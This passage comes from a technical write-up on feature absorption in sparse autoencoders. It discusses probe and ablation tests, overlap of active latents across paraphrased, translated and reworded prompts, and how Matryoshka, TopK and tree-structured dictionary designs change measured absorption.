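| One latent supplies most of the direction, but ablating it has no effect | The concept is present in both activations, but there is no evidence that the model uses it for this answer in prompt A |
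| Ablation has a large effect even without the probe direction | The answer depends on something else in the latent, so the effect is not evidence of absorption |
| Many latents each supply a little | Absorption may be shared, or the dictionary may spread the concept thinly |
| Most of the direction is in the reconstruction error | The dictionary failed to encode the concept at this token |

If no latent stands out in prompt A, the main latent's pre-activation is worth checking. A value just below the cutoff suggests that the latent narrowly missed a threshold, or that only a fixed number of latents can be active and others ranked higher.

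The ablation step needs an output that depends on the concept. Spelling has an obvious one, but a prompt about contract law may have no single next word that shows whether the model represents the concept "legal text". The researcher can append a question such as "Is this a legal document?" and measure the model's preference for "yes". In a left-to-right model, added text can't change the activations of earlier tokens, so the active sets being compared stay the same. However, an effect on the answer would show only that the model can use the direction to answer the question. The model might not use it when continuing the original prompt.

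The test covers one concept at one layer, so even a clear result doesn't establish that the model processes the two prompts identically. Later layers may combine "starts with S" with other information differently for each prompt, and the prompts may differ in other concepts that affect the output.

### Probes that find unused information

The projection score is weaker evidence than the original test, which includes a causal step, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. Chanin and colleagues accepted a test that fails in later layers because it could show that absorbing latents affect the model's answers. Karvonen and colleagues gave up that evidence to cover every layer. A researcher with a single pair of prompts can run both tests in the early and middle layers, since one pair requires few ablations.

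Another experiment by Chanin and colleagues suggests that the model uses first-letter latents. They set the main latent for a word's true letter to zero and raised the main latent for a random letter to its average value on words with that letter. If the model relied on these latents, it should name the new letter. In layers 7 to 9, this edit changed the model's answers substantially on average with the best dictionaries, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, because setting an already inactive latent to zero has no effect, and the absorbing latent would still supply the old letter.

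The probe direction may partly reflect features that merely correlate with the concept, because logistic regression is fitted only to separate the labelled groups. A probe for "legal text" trained on contracts and recipes might partly detect formal language. A latent for formal language would then have a positive cosine with the probe and could look like an absorbing latent. Ablation doesn't fully solve this, because the chosen output may also depend on formality. Adding informal texts about law and formal texts about other subjects to the training data would help.

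The main latent can also fire when the concept is absent. In dictionaries with a high L0, Chanin and colleagues found first-letter latents with high recall but low precision. These latents also fired on many words that begin with other letters. When such a latent fires on both prompts, that is weak evidence that both carry the concept, so the probe is useful even when the active sets agree.

### Concepts other than first letters

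First letters are an unusually clean concept because each word has exactly one, the labels are certain, and a model can output the answer in a single token. Gemma 2 2B identifies first letters accurately even in long tokens, although its ability to spell out the whole token declines with length. "Legal text" is much harder to label. An email about a lease, for example, might or might not count. If the researcher's definition differs from the one the model learned, some apparent misses will be labelling errors.

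The model also needs to represent the concept well. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B in several tests that rely on labelled concepts, including the absorption test. They attribute this to the smaller model representing concepts such as spelling less well. A low absorption score on a small model could therefore mean that the model represents the concept too weakly for much absorption to occur.

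Researchers have begun to test hierarchies other than first letters. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the first-letter test to families of concepts in GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues studied families of related concepts in Pythia-160m, where the structure of parent and child decoder columns recovered the predicted ordering, both in the families they first examined and in a held-out set from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. However, they measured how far a shared latent replaces specific ones, so their results don't show how often a general latent fails to fire. The rates for letters may not apply to concepts such as "legal text", because the toy models suggest that rates depend on how often parent and child occur together, which probably varies a lot between concepts.

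### Signs that need no labels

Labels are expensive, and they exist only for concepts that someone has thought to test. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for absorption in the dictionary's weights instead. In the $\delta$ model from their proof, the cosines between the main latent and the child's latent are

$$\text{decoders: } \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}, \qquad \text{encoders: } \frac{-\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}$$

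Without absorption, the cosine similarity between the two latents' decoder columns is zero, as is the one between their encoders. At $\delta = 0.5$, these are 0.45 and −0.45 respectively. One could search a dictionary for pairs of latents whose decoder columns point partly in the same direction while their encoders point partly in opposite directions.

The team warns that encoders and decoders may differ for other reasons, one of which is interference between overlapping features. Suppose a model has two unrelated features whose directions have a cosine of $c$. To measure each feature without interference from the other, the encoders must cancel the overlap, which gives them a cosine of exactly $-c$. Two features with an overlap of 0.45 would therefore produce the same pair of cosines as absorption with $\delta = 0.5$. Overlapping directions are common in language models, so this pattern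 can suggest which latents to examine but can't establish absorption. A probe and an ablation can provide further evidence by testing whether the child's latent carries a direction that the model uses for the parent.

Another approach is to examine how pairs of latents fire. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, developed measures of this kind and applied them to dictionaries trained on images. Three of the measures bear on absorption:

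- Activation implication is the share of inputs with an active child latent on which the parent latent is also active. Full absorption lowers it.
- Activation dominance is the share of inputs on which the parent latent's value is at least as high as the child's, among inputs where both fire.
- Conditional correlation is the rank correlation between the parent latent's value and that of its strongest child, among inputs where at least one child fires.

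The last two are meant to detect what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, in which the parent latent stays active but weakens as the child latent gets stronger. This resembles partial absorption in the toy models. Soft absorption doesn't change Jaccard overlap unless the parent falls below a threshold.

To apply these measures without labels, the researchers first had to identify parent and child latents. They ran 500,000 images through each dictionary trained on CLIP or DINOv2, two models that turn images into vectors. They linked two latents if one was active in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the other was, giving more weight to cases where the other fired strongly. They then computed the measures on a separate set of 500,000 images. They also tested dictionaries trained on Gemma 4's internal activations for small patches of images.

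This linking rule excludes the pairs that hard absorption affects most. If the "starts with S" latent never fires on "short", its activation implication with the "short" latent is zero, so the rule would not link them. High implication scores in the resulting hierarchy therefore result largely from how the researchers built it. When they linked latents with a different similarity measure, the scores were substantially lower.

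Soft absorption was still visible among the linked pairs. Dominance and conditional correlation were both low in an ordinary TopK dictionary. The average correlation was positive for every type of dictionary that produced a hierarchy, but each type had many parent latents with a negative correlation, meaning they weakened as their children strengthened.

Whether this correlation reveals absorption depends on how the underlying features vary. Let the parent have strength $s$ and the child strength $t$. In the $\delta$ model, the child's latent then has the value $t$ and the main latent has the value $s - \delta t$, as long as that is positive. With $\delta = 0.5$, two patterns of input give opposite results:

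| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Main latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The degree of absorption is the same in every row, but the correlation between the latents is −1 in the top three, where the parent's strength is constant, and +1 in the bottom three, where the two features strengthen together. A negative correlation could also arise without absorption, if the parent feature itself were weaker on inputs where the child was strong.

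Dominance has a similar weakness. Grandien and colleagues give the example of a picture of an egg, where the "egg" latent may reasonably fire more strongly than its parent "chicken" because the picture clearly shows an egg but not the kind of bird. They therefore intend the measure to apply on average across a dataset, not to each image.

The hierarchies can also be misleading. In one dictionary trained on CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with captions, swimming pools and billiard tables shared the parent "pool". The researchers' measures of a hierarchy's structure agreed well with the known categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, but they did not check the measures of soft absorption this way.

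When researchers compare prompts, these signs are most useful for deciding which latents to test. If a general latent tends to weaken whenever a specific one fires strongly, a researcher who finds the general latent missing from one prompt has good reason to train a probe before concluding that the concept is missing too.

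## What measured overlaps between prompts show

Three studies from 2026 compared active sets for prompts that clearly share a concept: a noun with and without adjectives, a sentence and its translations, and a request with different text around it. A large part of the active set changed in all three. Absorption could explain more or less of that change depending on the study's design, especially whether the compared tokens contain the same word.

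### Nouns that lose latents

Bolik and colleagues built 200 chains of phrases, each starting with a bare noun and then adding as many as five adjectives for properties such as colour, size and condition. They put the words "This is a" before each phrase. The lost-latent rate is the share of the latents firing on the bare noun that stop firing on it when adjectives come first.

This rate was typically between 20 and 60 per cent. With one adjective, it rose through the layers and levelled off at around 50 per cent in the deeper ones. It increased by roughly 20 percentage points as the phrases grew from one adjective to five, and the first adjective usually removed more latents than any later one. If both active sets are the same size, a loss of 20 per cent gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.67, and a loss of 60 per cent gives 0.25.

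In the first of two checks on the lost latents, the team applied each layer's encoder to the activations at earlier layers. In Gemma 3 270M, the small model behind their main results, about 60 per cent of the latents lost in the middle layers had fired earlier, usually on the noun itself. The team infers that the model still uses a large fraction of the lost latents. However, an encoder may behave differently on layers it wasn't trained on, so some of these earlier activations could be false positives.

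For the second check, Bolik and colleagues classified a latent's pre-activation as near zero if it lay between minus and plus the latent's JumpReLU threshold, and as negative if it lay below that range. Among the lost latents that had fired earlier, about 80 per cent were near zero on the noun and few were negative. The team concludes that these latents had dropped out of the representation without a negative component suppressing them.

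### The argument against absorption

Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause of these losses, although it is an obvious candidate, since a latent for the more specific phrase could fire while a general latent for the noun does not. Their dictionaries for Gemma 3 are all Matryoshka dictionaries, a design that reduces absorption by training the general latents to work without the specific ones. They argue that if absorption caused most of the losses, these dictionaries should behave differently from those for GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but the trends were broadly the same.

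This comparison is weak because the two kinds of dictionary never describe the same model. A difference between Gemma and Llama could offset a difference between the dictionaries. Matryoshka training also reduces absorption without ending it. Suppose that an ordinary dictionary loses 50 per cent of a noun's latents, and that Matryoshka training would prevent two thirds of the losses caused by absorption. These numbers are invented, but they show how large absorption's part would have to be before anyone noticed:

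| Loss due to absorption | Total loss, ordinary dictionary | Total loss, Matryoshka dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50% | 47% |
| 15 points | 50% | 40% |
| 40 points | 50% | 23% |

The rate varies so much with layer and model that a difference between 50 and 40 per cent would not stand out across models, though a difference between 50 and 23 per cent probably would. The argument is therefore evidence against absorption as the dominant cause, but absorption could still contribute substantially.

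Similar totals can also have different causes. The GPT-2 dictionaries use TopK, so some of a noun's latents must stop firing when others start, even without absorption.

The pre-activations may look like further evidence against absorption, because an absorbed latent's encoder subtracts the child feature. In the $\delta$ model, though, that subtraction typically brings the latent to about zero. Let "shovel" be the parent, with strength 1, and "yellow shovel" the child, with strength $t$. The main latent's pre-activation on the noun is then $1 - \delta t$. With a threshold of 0.3, the possible outcomes include:

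| $\delta$ | Child's strength | Pre-activation | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | Still active |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.25 | Near zero |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | Near zero |
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.20 | Near zero |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.50 | Negative |

Under full absorption, the value should therefore be near zero whenever the child is about as strong as the parent. This is an inference from the toy model that Bolik and colleagues don't make. It fits the earlier finding that first-letter latents in sparse TopK dictionaries usually kept a positive pre-activation on tokens where a more specific latent fired instead.

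"Near zero" is also a broad category. Karne measured thresholds in one dictionary from Gemma Scope 2, the suite that supplied Bolik and colleagues' Gemma dictionaries. At layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B, the median threshold was 339 and the median active latent had a value of 518. If a latent with a threshold of 339 fell from 518 to either 330 or −330, it would count as near zero. The category therefore includes both latents that narrowly missed their threshold and latents that lost all their input, and either could happen with or without absorption.

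The pattern was broadly similar in Llama 3.1 8B, but not in Mistral 7B or GPT-2. In Mistral 7B, almost all lost latents were negative. Its dictionary uses ReLU, which has no learned threshold, so the team chose a limit of 0.1 for every latent. They based this limit on the angles between directions and describe it as pragmatic. In a model with large activations, nearly any inactive latent could fall below −0.1, so the contrast with Gemma may partly reflect the choice of limit. In GPT-2, neither category accounted for many losses. For one-token nouns, the remaining lost latents must have had pre-activations above 0.1 but ranked below other latents.

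The activity at earlier layers is also compatible with absorption. At an early layer, the noun's activation may contain "shovel" but not "yellow shovel", because attention has not yet brought in the adjective. The general latent would fire at that layer and stop firing at later ones, once the child feature was present. But a gradual change in how the model represents the noun would produce the same pattern.

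### Better reasons for doubt

The design is a stronger reason to think that absorption plays a limited part. Both prompts contain the same noun, so if a latent for "shovel" has fully absorbed a general latent such as "tool", the general latent doesn't fire with or without the adjective, and this absorption doesn't make the active sets differ. Absorption can make the general latent fire in one prompt but not the other only if the child latent depends on the adjective.

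The dictionary would also need a latent for that child, and 16,000 latents can hardly include one for each of several hundred adjective-noun phrases. Children could be broader, such as "a physical object whose colour the text has mentioned", but someone would have to find them. If the loss rate is 50 per cent, these broader latents would have to absorb a large share of what the model represents at an ordinary noun.

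Some of the lost latents probably reflect real differences between the phrases. In the bare phrase the noun follows "a", and in every other phrase it follows an adjective. A latent that fires on a noun directly after an article should stop firing when the first adjective is added and stay off when the second is added. That would help explain why the first adjective removes the most latents. Bolik and colleagues similarly suggest that the first adjective shifts the representation more than later ones do.

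They also tested whether interference between overlapping decoder columns could explain the losses. They added random combinations of up to 2,000 decoder columns to the noun's activation, each scaled to the activation's length. In some layers of the Gemma models, combinations with only positive coefficients removed about as many latents as real adjectives did. But these losses occurred mainly in early and middle layers, while the losses from real adjectives grew with depth. The team concludes that interference may contribute to the losses but isn't sufficient to explain them. An adjective presumably adds far fewer directions than these combinations, so the experiment is a rough guide to an adjective's effect.

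The toy-model results also can't show whether absorption causes the losses in language models. The toy model's features occurred independently, each with a probability of 0.2, so there were no parent and child features for absorption to act on. Dictionaries trained on that data mostly kept the expected latents when two features were combined, with scores between 0.8 and 1.0, but those scores don't make absorption a less likely cause of the losses in language models.

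### A comparison with the underlying activations

Bolik and colleagues also ran an experiment with a control that the adjective test lacks. They took words from psychology studies of categories, such as "hawk" and "penguin" for birds, and grouped them once by the Jaccard overlap of their active sets and once by the cosine similarity of their residual-stream activations. The cosine similarity doesn't depend on a dictionary, so if the first grouping is worse, the cause must be the dictionary or the reduction of its values to a list of active latents.

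They scored each grouping against the human categories with adjusted mutual information, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. These are the best scores at any layer, and the Gemma row averages five model sizes:

| Model | Dictionary | Cosine of activations | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Matryoshka, 16,000 latents, highest L0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 Small | TopK, 32,000 latents | 0.30 | 0.22 |
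| Llama 3.1 8B | JumpReLU, 32,000 latents | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | ReLU, 65,000 latents | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Absorption is likely in categories, since "bird" is the parent of "hawk" and "penguin". If a dictionary absorbs "bird" into latents for particular species, prompts about two different birds will have less in common in their sets of active latents than in their activations. This gap is largest for Llama and GPT-2 and absent for the Matryoshka dictionaries in the table, as we would expect from absorption.

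The sparser Gemma dictionaries weaken this interpretation because they are also Matryoshka dictionaries but scored only about 0.37 to 0.39 on average. Sparser dictionaries tend to show more absorption, but they also produce smaller active sets, which make any overlap noisier. Mistral's small gap doesn't fit the pattern well either, although its dictionaries cover only a few layers.

In the same experiment, Bolik and colleagues tested whether typical members of a category overlap more with the category's name. People judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. For most categories, the rank correlation between overlap and human ratings was close to zero. The correlation for cosine similarity was also weak, so the mismatch with human ratings is already present in the underlying activations, and absorption isn't needed to explain it.

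### The same sentence in another language or script

Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, along with paraphrases that changed the wording. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one to the other, so a researcher can change the script and nothing else. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases and native speakers checked them, correcting 4 per cent of the English ones, 9 per cent of the Russian and 29 per cent of the Serbian, usually by changing one to three words.

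The table gives the average overlap across the layers of Gemma 3 27B, at the final token of each sentence. The last column converts it to the share of latents in common, assuming that both sets have the same size:

| What differs | Pair | Overlap | Latents in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording | English and its paraphrase | 0.63 | 77% |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 67% |
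| Script, language and wording | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 56% |
| Everything, including meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 23% |

More than half of the latents are therefore shared when only the meaning stays the same, compared with about a quarter for unrelated text. The overlap for shared meaning peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Cyrillic text has more tokens than the same text in Latin letters, but this difference explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in overlap between the two scripts. The ordering also held in Llama 3.1 8B, where the overlaps were lower throughout and the overlap across scripts was 0.48.

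Absorption could account for some, but not all, of the missing latents. Changing the script removes about 16 per cent, and some of those should change because they track the script. Latents that respond to Russian word endings or to a particular choice of words should also change. Karne separately measured how often a latent for the content fails to fire on the same content, which is the rate that matters here.

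For that test, Karne selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose automatic labels described a topic or meaning. A miss is a case where such a latent doesn't fire on another version of the same sentence:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
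| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average for the two Serbian scripts is 30.1 per cent, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. At layer 16, it is only 1.4 times the paraphrase rate. Selecting only latents that had fired on the English original exaggerates these ratios somewhat, so Karne treats the absolute differences between languages as upper bounds. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, since neither script was used in the selection.

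In one such miss, a latent labelled "musical instruments" fired on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about how to move a violin bow, but not on the Serbian version in Cyrillic. Someone who compared only the sets of active latents might conclude that the Serbian Cyrillic version was not about musical instruments.

Karne didn't test for absorption. The study examines each missed latent separately and doesn't identify which latents fire in its place. Karne suggests that a more general latent might fire instead of a specific one, which is the reverse of the "short" example, where a specific latent replaced a general one.

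A manual check limits how many misses absorption could explain. Karne examined 60 of them and judged that the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58 per cent of the sentences. In the rest, the latent had responded to something its label didn't describe. The average Serbian miss rate over the four layers is about 24 per cent, so if the sample is representative, about 14 per cent of all cases are misses of a concept that the sentence contains. That is a rough upper limit on absorption of the labelled concepts, and it also includes any misses caused by thresholds or weak representation. The sample is small, and only one person annotated it. Absorption could also affect whatever unlabelled feature the latent tracks.

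The pattern across scripts makes absorption a less likely explanation for the extra misses in Cyrillic. Absorption requires specific latents, which a dictionary is more likely to have for common material than for rare. Karne cites estimates that Serbian makes up under 0.3 per cent of web pages and that about 70 per cent of Serbian usage is in Latin letters. We would therefore expect more absorption in the Latin version, but the misses are more frequent in Cyrillic. A simpler explanation is that the model represents the content more weakly in the rarer script. Karne also points to training coverage. A probe trained on both scripts could test this explanation.

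A study of artificial romanisation seems at first to contradict the high overlap between scripts. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) converted text from other scripts into Latin letters and ran it through Gemma 2 2B. The romanised text had little overlap with the same language in its native script and almost none with English.

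The two studies compare different sets, so both results can be true. Verma and colleagues compared only latents they had selected for their association with particular languages, whereas Karne compared all the latents that fired on a sentence. Suppose 22 latents fire on each version of a sentence, and three of them are tied to the script. If changing the script replaces all three, the script latents have an overlap of zero, but the full sets still share 19 of 25 distinct latents, an overlap of 0.76. Karne adds that romanised text is rare in practice, so romanising a sentence makes it less natural as well as changing its script.

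Verma and colleagues found the same pattern in the model's raw neurons, which don't come from a sparse autoencoder. Absorption happens only in a dictionary, so it can't explain the neuron result and isn't needed to explain the matching result for latents.

### The same request with different text around it

Mei and Ma kept the request the same and changed its surroundings. They used 1,000 short English prompts and 27 public dictionaries for eight models, and compared active sets at the last token of a phrase that every version preserved. One of their prompts is about Maya, who bought two tickets for a jazz concert:

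| Change | Example | Overlap | Original latents that stop firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text first | "The office window was closed before lunch." | 0.38 | 47% |
| Distracting task first | A note about bicycles, to be ignored | 0.36 | 49% |
| Instruction first | "Restate and answer this same request:" | 0.39 | 45% |
| Format label | "Prompt:" | 0.38 | 48% |
| Extra punctuation | A comma after "tickets" | 0.69 | 19% |
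| One word replaced | "Olivia" for "Maya" | 0.78 | 13% |

Text placed before a request reduces the overlap about as much as translating and paraphrasing did in Karne's study. The two changes may still affect the model differently, because the studies measured overlap in different ways. Karne used one family of dictionaries and the final token of each sentence, while Mei and Ma averaged over several dictionary designs and used a token inside the prompt. Mei and Ma's table also doesn't include unrelated requests, so it is unclear how far 0.38 is from the overlap that any two prompts would have.

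As in the adjective study, the two versions are compared at the same word, so absorption by a latent for that word should usually affect both sets of active latents in the same way. Absorption can lower the overlap only if the added text introduces a child feature at that token, or if partial absorption has left a general latent so weak that a small change turns it off.

Mei and Ma's method doesn't distinguish absorption from other causes. They select up to 20 latents whose values change most, provided the change recurs in the same direction across variants. Among these latents, decreases made up 59 to 77 per cent of the total change.

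The toy model of absorption predicts a different balance of decreases and increases. If the added text introduces one child that fully absorbs one parent, the parent's main latent falls from 1 to 0 and the child's latent rises from 0 to 1.41, so decreases make up 41 per cent of the change. If the child absorbed three parents, three latents would switch off and the child's would rise to 2, so decreases would make up 60 per cent. Simple absorption of one parent by one child therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the observed shares don't rule out more complicated forms.

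Mei and Ma tested one small model, Pythia-70M, by blocking attention to the added text. The selected latents' response fell to 5.5 per cent of its original size for unrelated text and 9.6 per cent for a distracting task (medians over three layers). Most of the response in this model therefore depended on information that attention carried from the added text to the compared token. The activation at that token did change, but this doesn't show that the model represented the request differently.

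The transformations changed the sets of active latents far more than they changed the decisions of a safety classifier trained on latent values. In separate experiments on Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, they altered between 4.2 and 9.5 per cent of the classifier's decisions. A classifier built on latents can therefore keep most of its decisions even when many of those latents change.

### Measuring absorption's share

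No published study appears to have directly measured how much of the difference between two prompts' active sets is due to absorption. The three designs above could provide the data. For each lost latent, a researcher would need to know whether other latents now supply its direction.

Take a latent $i$ that had the value $a_i$ on the bare noun and doesn't fire after the adjective. Let $a_j$ and $a'_j$ be the values of every other latent before and after the change, and let all decoder columns have length 1. The share of the lost contribution that other latents replace is

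$$R_i = \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} (a'_j - a_j)\,(d_j \cdot d_i)}{a_i}$$

Under full absorption in the toy model, the main latent falls from 1 to 0. The child's latent rises from 0 to $\sqrt{2}$, and its cosine with the main latent's column is $1/\sqrt{2}$, so $R_i$ is 1. If the main latent falls below its threshold and no other latent changes, $R_i$ is 0 and the missing part appears in the reconstruction error. $R_i$ is also about 0 if the model represents the concept more weakly. Many small chance alignments could add up to a positive $R_i$, so the researcher should compute the same quantity for randomly chosen latents.

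A value near 1 wouldn't be enough on its own to show absorption. A latent for nouns after an article might be replaced by one for nouns after an adjective, and their columns would probably overlap because both describe nouns. That would be a recognisable split, though. The researcher would still need to run the probe and ablation tests, with a probe trained on phrases with and without adjectives.

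To test Bolik and colleagues' argument about Matryoshka dictionaries, someone could run the same 200 chains through two dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model, with the same width and L0, one with the Matryoshka loss and one without. If absorption causes many of the lost latents, the Matryoshka dictionary should lose fewer, and the difference should come mainly from latents with $R_i$ near 1. If both dictionaries lose latents at nearly the same rate and few of the lost latents have $R_i$ near 1, most of them must have been lost for another reason.

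## How the choice of dictionary changes the apparent difference

Two dictionaries trained on the same layer can show different overlap between the same two prompts. For example, the "starts with S" latent might fire on "snake" but not on "short" in one dictionary, and on both in the other. Both dictionaries decompose the same activations, so the difference must come from the dictionaries. Their width, sparsity, design and even random seed each affect which latents two prompts appear to share.

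### Width and sparsity

Chanin and colleagues compared Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and about 65,000 latents over a range of L0 values. Wider and sparser dictionaries showed more absorption. Both trends make sense if absorption reduces the number of active latents, since a wide dictionary has more specific latents that can absorb a general feature, and a sparse one benefits more from each latent it leaves inactive.

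Karvonen and colleagues also found that absorption increased with width in Gemma Scope dictionaries of up to a million latents, for both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained their own dictionaries on 500 million tokens each, regardless of width, so undertraining may explain part of the trend in those dictionaries. As the width of those dictionaries increased, reconstruction and automated interpretability scores generally improved while absorption got worse. A researcher who chooses a dictionary by those two common measures may therefore choose one with more absorption.

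Chanin and colleagues found that the most affected letters varied from dictionary to dictionary, so a dictionary that works well for "starts with S" may work badly for "starts with T". The best sparsity for classifying with a first-letter latent also varies. On average, F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in later layers, but rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 available. No dictionary matched the probe. Researchers studying several concepts therefore can't rely on one sparsity setting to suit them all.

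Sparsity also changes the kind of error a latent makes. Dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have precise first-letter latents that missed many words, while those with a high L0 had latents that caught most of the right words and many wrong ones. The following example uses invented values for precision and recall, and assumes that a tenth of all words begin with S and that the latent's errors on different words are independent:

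| | Low L0 | High L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Latent fires on both of two S words | 25% | 90% |
| Latent fires on both words when only one begins with S | 0.06% | 15% |

The sparse dictionary would miss three quarters of the pairs where both words begin with S. The dense one would find most of them, but it would also show a shared "starts with S" latent for about one in seven pairs where only one word does.

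No setting removes absorption. In the $\delta$ model, absorption lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the penalty's weight $\lambda$. A smaller $\lambda$ therefore weakens the incentive to absorb but doesn't reverse it, and with $\lambda$ at zero, nothing keeps the dictionary sparse. A narrow dictionary with no latent for "short" can't absorb anything into that latent, but narrow dictionaries are also the most prone to hedging, where one latent mixes correlated features. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing width or sparsity is unlikely to solve the problem.

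### Matryoshka dictionaries

A Matryoshka dictionary, named after the Russian nesting dolls, changes the training loss instead. Its latents have a fixed order, and training requires several nested groups of them to reconstruct the activation separately. If $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

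plus any sparsity penalty. The sum runs over the sizes of the groups. In one version with 24,576 latents, the groups contain the first 1,536, the first 4,608, the first 13,824 and finally all of them. The smallest group has to reconstruct every activation as well as it can with few latents, which favours general features. The specific latents come later and add detail.

Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest group and the "short" latent is not. If the "short" latent absorbs the "starts with S" direction, the smallest group can no longer reconstruct that direction on the token "short", because the latent that now supplies it is outside the group. In an ordinary dictionary, absorption does not cause this reconstruction error.

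A calculation with the $\delta$ model, which goes beyond the published proof, shows how much this matters. On an input with both features, the main latent has the value $1 - \delta$, so the smallest group misses $\delta d_1$ as well as the whole of $d_2$. Its squared error is $1 + \delta^2$, which is $\delta^2$ more than without absorption. The full dictionary still reconstructs the input perfectly, and the L1 penalty still falls by $\lambda\delta$. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and one inner group, the loss on such an input changes as follows:

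| $\delta$ | Ordinary dictionary | Matryoshka dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| 1 | −0.20 | +0.80 |

Full absorption minimizes the ordinary dictionary's loss, while the Matryoshka dictionary's loss is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$, or 0.1 here, where the main latent still fires at 0.9 and remains in the active set. TopK has no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees a place for another latent. In this example, full absorption is worthwhile only if that latent reduces the total error by more than 1.

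The nested loss doesn't protect against absorption when the general and specific latents enter at the same level, because every group then contains either both or neither. This could easily happen to a general feature that is too rare to be included in the smallest group. The smallest group is also itself a narrow dictionary, which makes hedging more likely there.

Matryoshka training can also raise overlaps for a reason unrelated to absorption. In the version with 24,576 latents, trained to an L0 of 32, an average of 20.7 active latents came from the first 1,536, so about 65 per cent of the active set came from 6 per cent of the dictionary. These latents fire often, so even unrelated prompts are likely to share some of them. A higher overlap than in an ordinary dictionary therefore doesn't by itself show that absorption was hiding shared concepts.

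### Absorption scores for different designs

Karvonen and colleagues trained seven designs on the same data in the same order, at three widths and six target levels of sparsity. Two of the designs are new here. Gated dictionaries separate the decision about whether a latent fires from the calculation of its strength, and p-annealing changes the sparsity penalty during training so that it comes closer to counting active latents. The table shows how the designs compared in Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 latents. Reconstruction is measured by how well the model still predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the activation:

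| Design | Reconstruction rank, L0 below 100 | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 1 | Less than ReLU, more than Matryoshka |
| TopK | 2 | Less than ReLU, more than Matryoshka |
| JumpReLU | 3 | Less than ReLU, more than Matryoshka |
| Gated | 4 | More than p-annealing |
| Matryoshka | 5 | Least |
| P-annealing | 6 | Less than Gated |
| ReLU | 7 | Most |

The team reports that hierarchical designs did 30 to 40 per cent better on absorption and on a test of removing unwanted correlations. Matryoshka's lead was clearest at an L0 of 40 to 200 and often disappeared above 200. When the team increased the width from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption worsened only slightly in Matryoshka dictionaries and more in the other six designs.

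The drawback of Matryoshka dictionaries is weaker reconstruction at low L0, where they ranked behind four other designs. The gap mostly closed at an L0 between 100 and 500, where every design except p-annealing and ReLU performed about equally well. Below that range, a Matryoshka dictionary leaves more of the activation in the reconstruction error, and if two prompts differ only in that error, the difference can't appear in their sets of active features.

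The benchmark may overstate how often a ReLU dictionary loses a shared latent. ReLU ranks last, but the benchmark's score includes partial absorption, and complete misses matter more for Jaccard overlap.

Two of the benchmark's authors, Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda, also worked on the Matryoshka design, so results from a separate group matter. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) have since found less absorption in Matryoshka than in TopK dictionaries, this time in GPT-2 small. They were testing a rival design and had no obvious reason to favour Matryoshka.

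Their own design assigns each specific latent to at most one parent latent and allows it to fire only when that parent does:

$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if its parent fires} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Latents without a parent can fire on any input. The loss again requires the general levels to reconstruct the activation without the specific ones. During training, the method reassigns specific latents that have stopped firing to parents whose inputs still have large reconstruction errors.

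If the dictionary arranges latents in a tree and lets each one fire only when its parent fires, a latent can't fully absorb its parent. But each latent has only one parent, and "short" begins with S, is an adjective and describes size. If the parent of the "short" latent is "words for size", the "short" latent can still absorb "starts with S". The rule can also make a small difference between prompts look larger, because when a parent narrowly misses its threshold on one prompt, all the latents below it drop out of the active set too.

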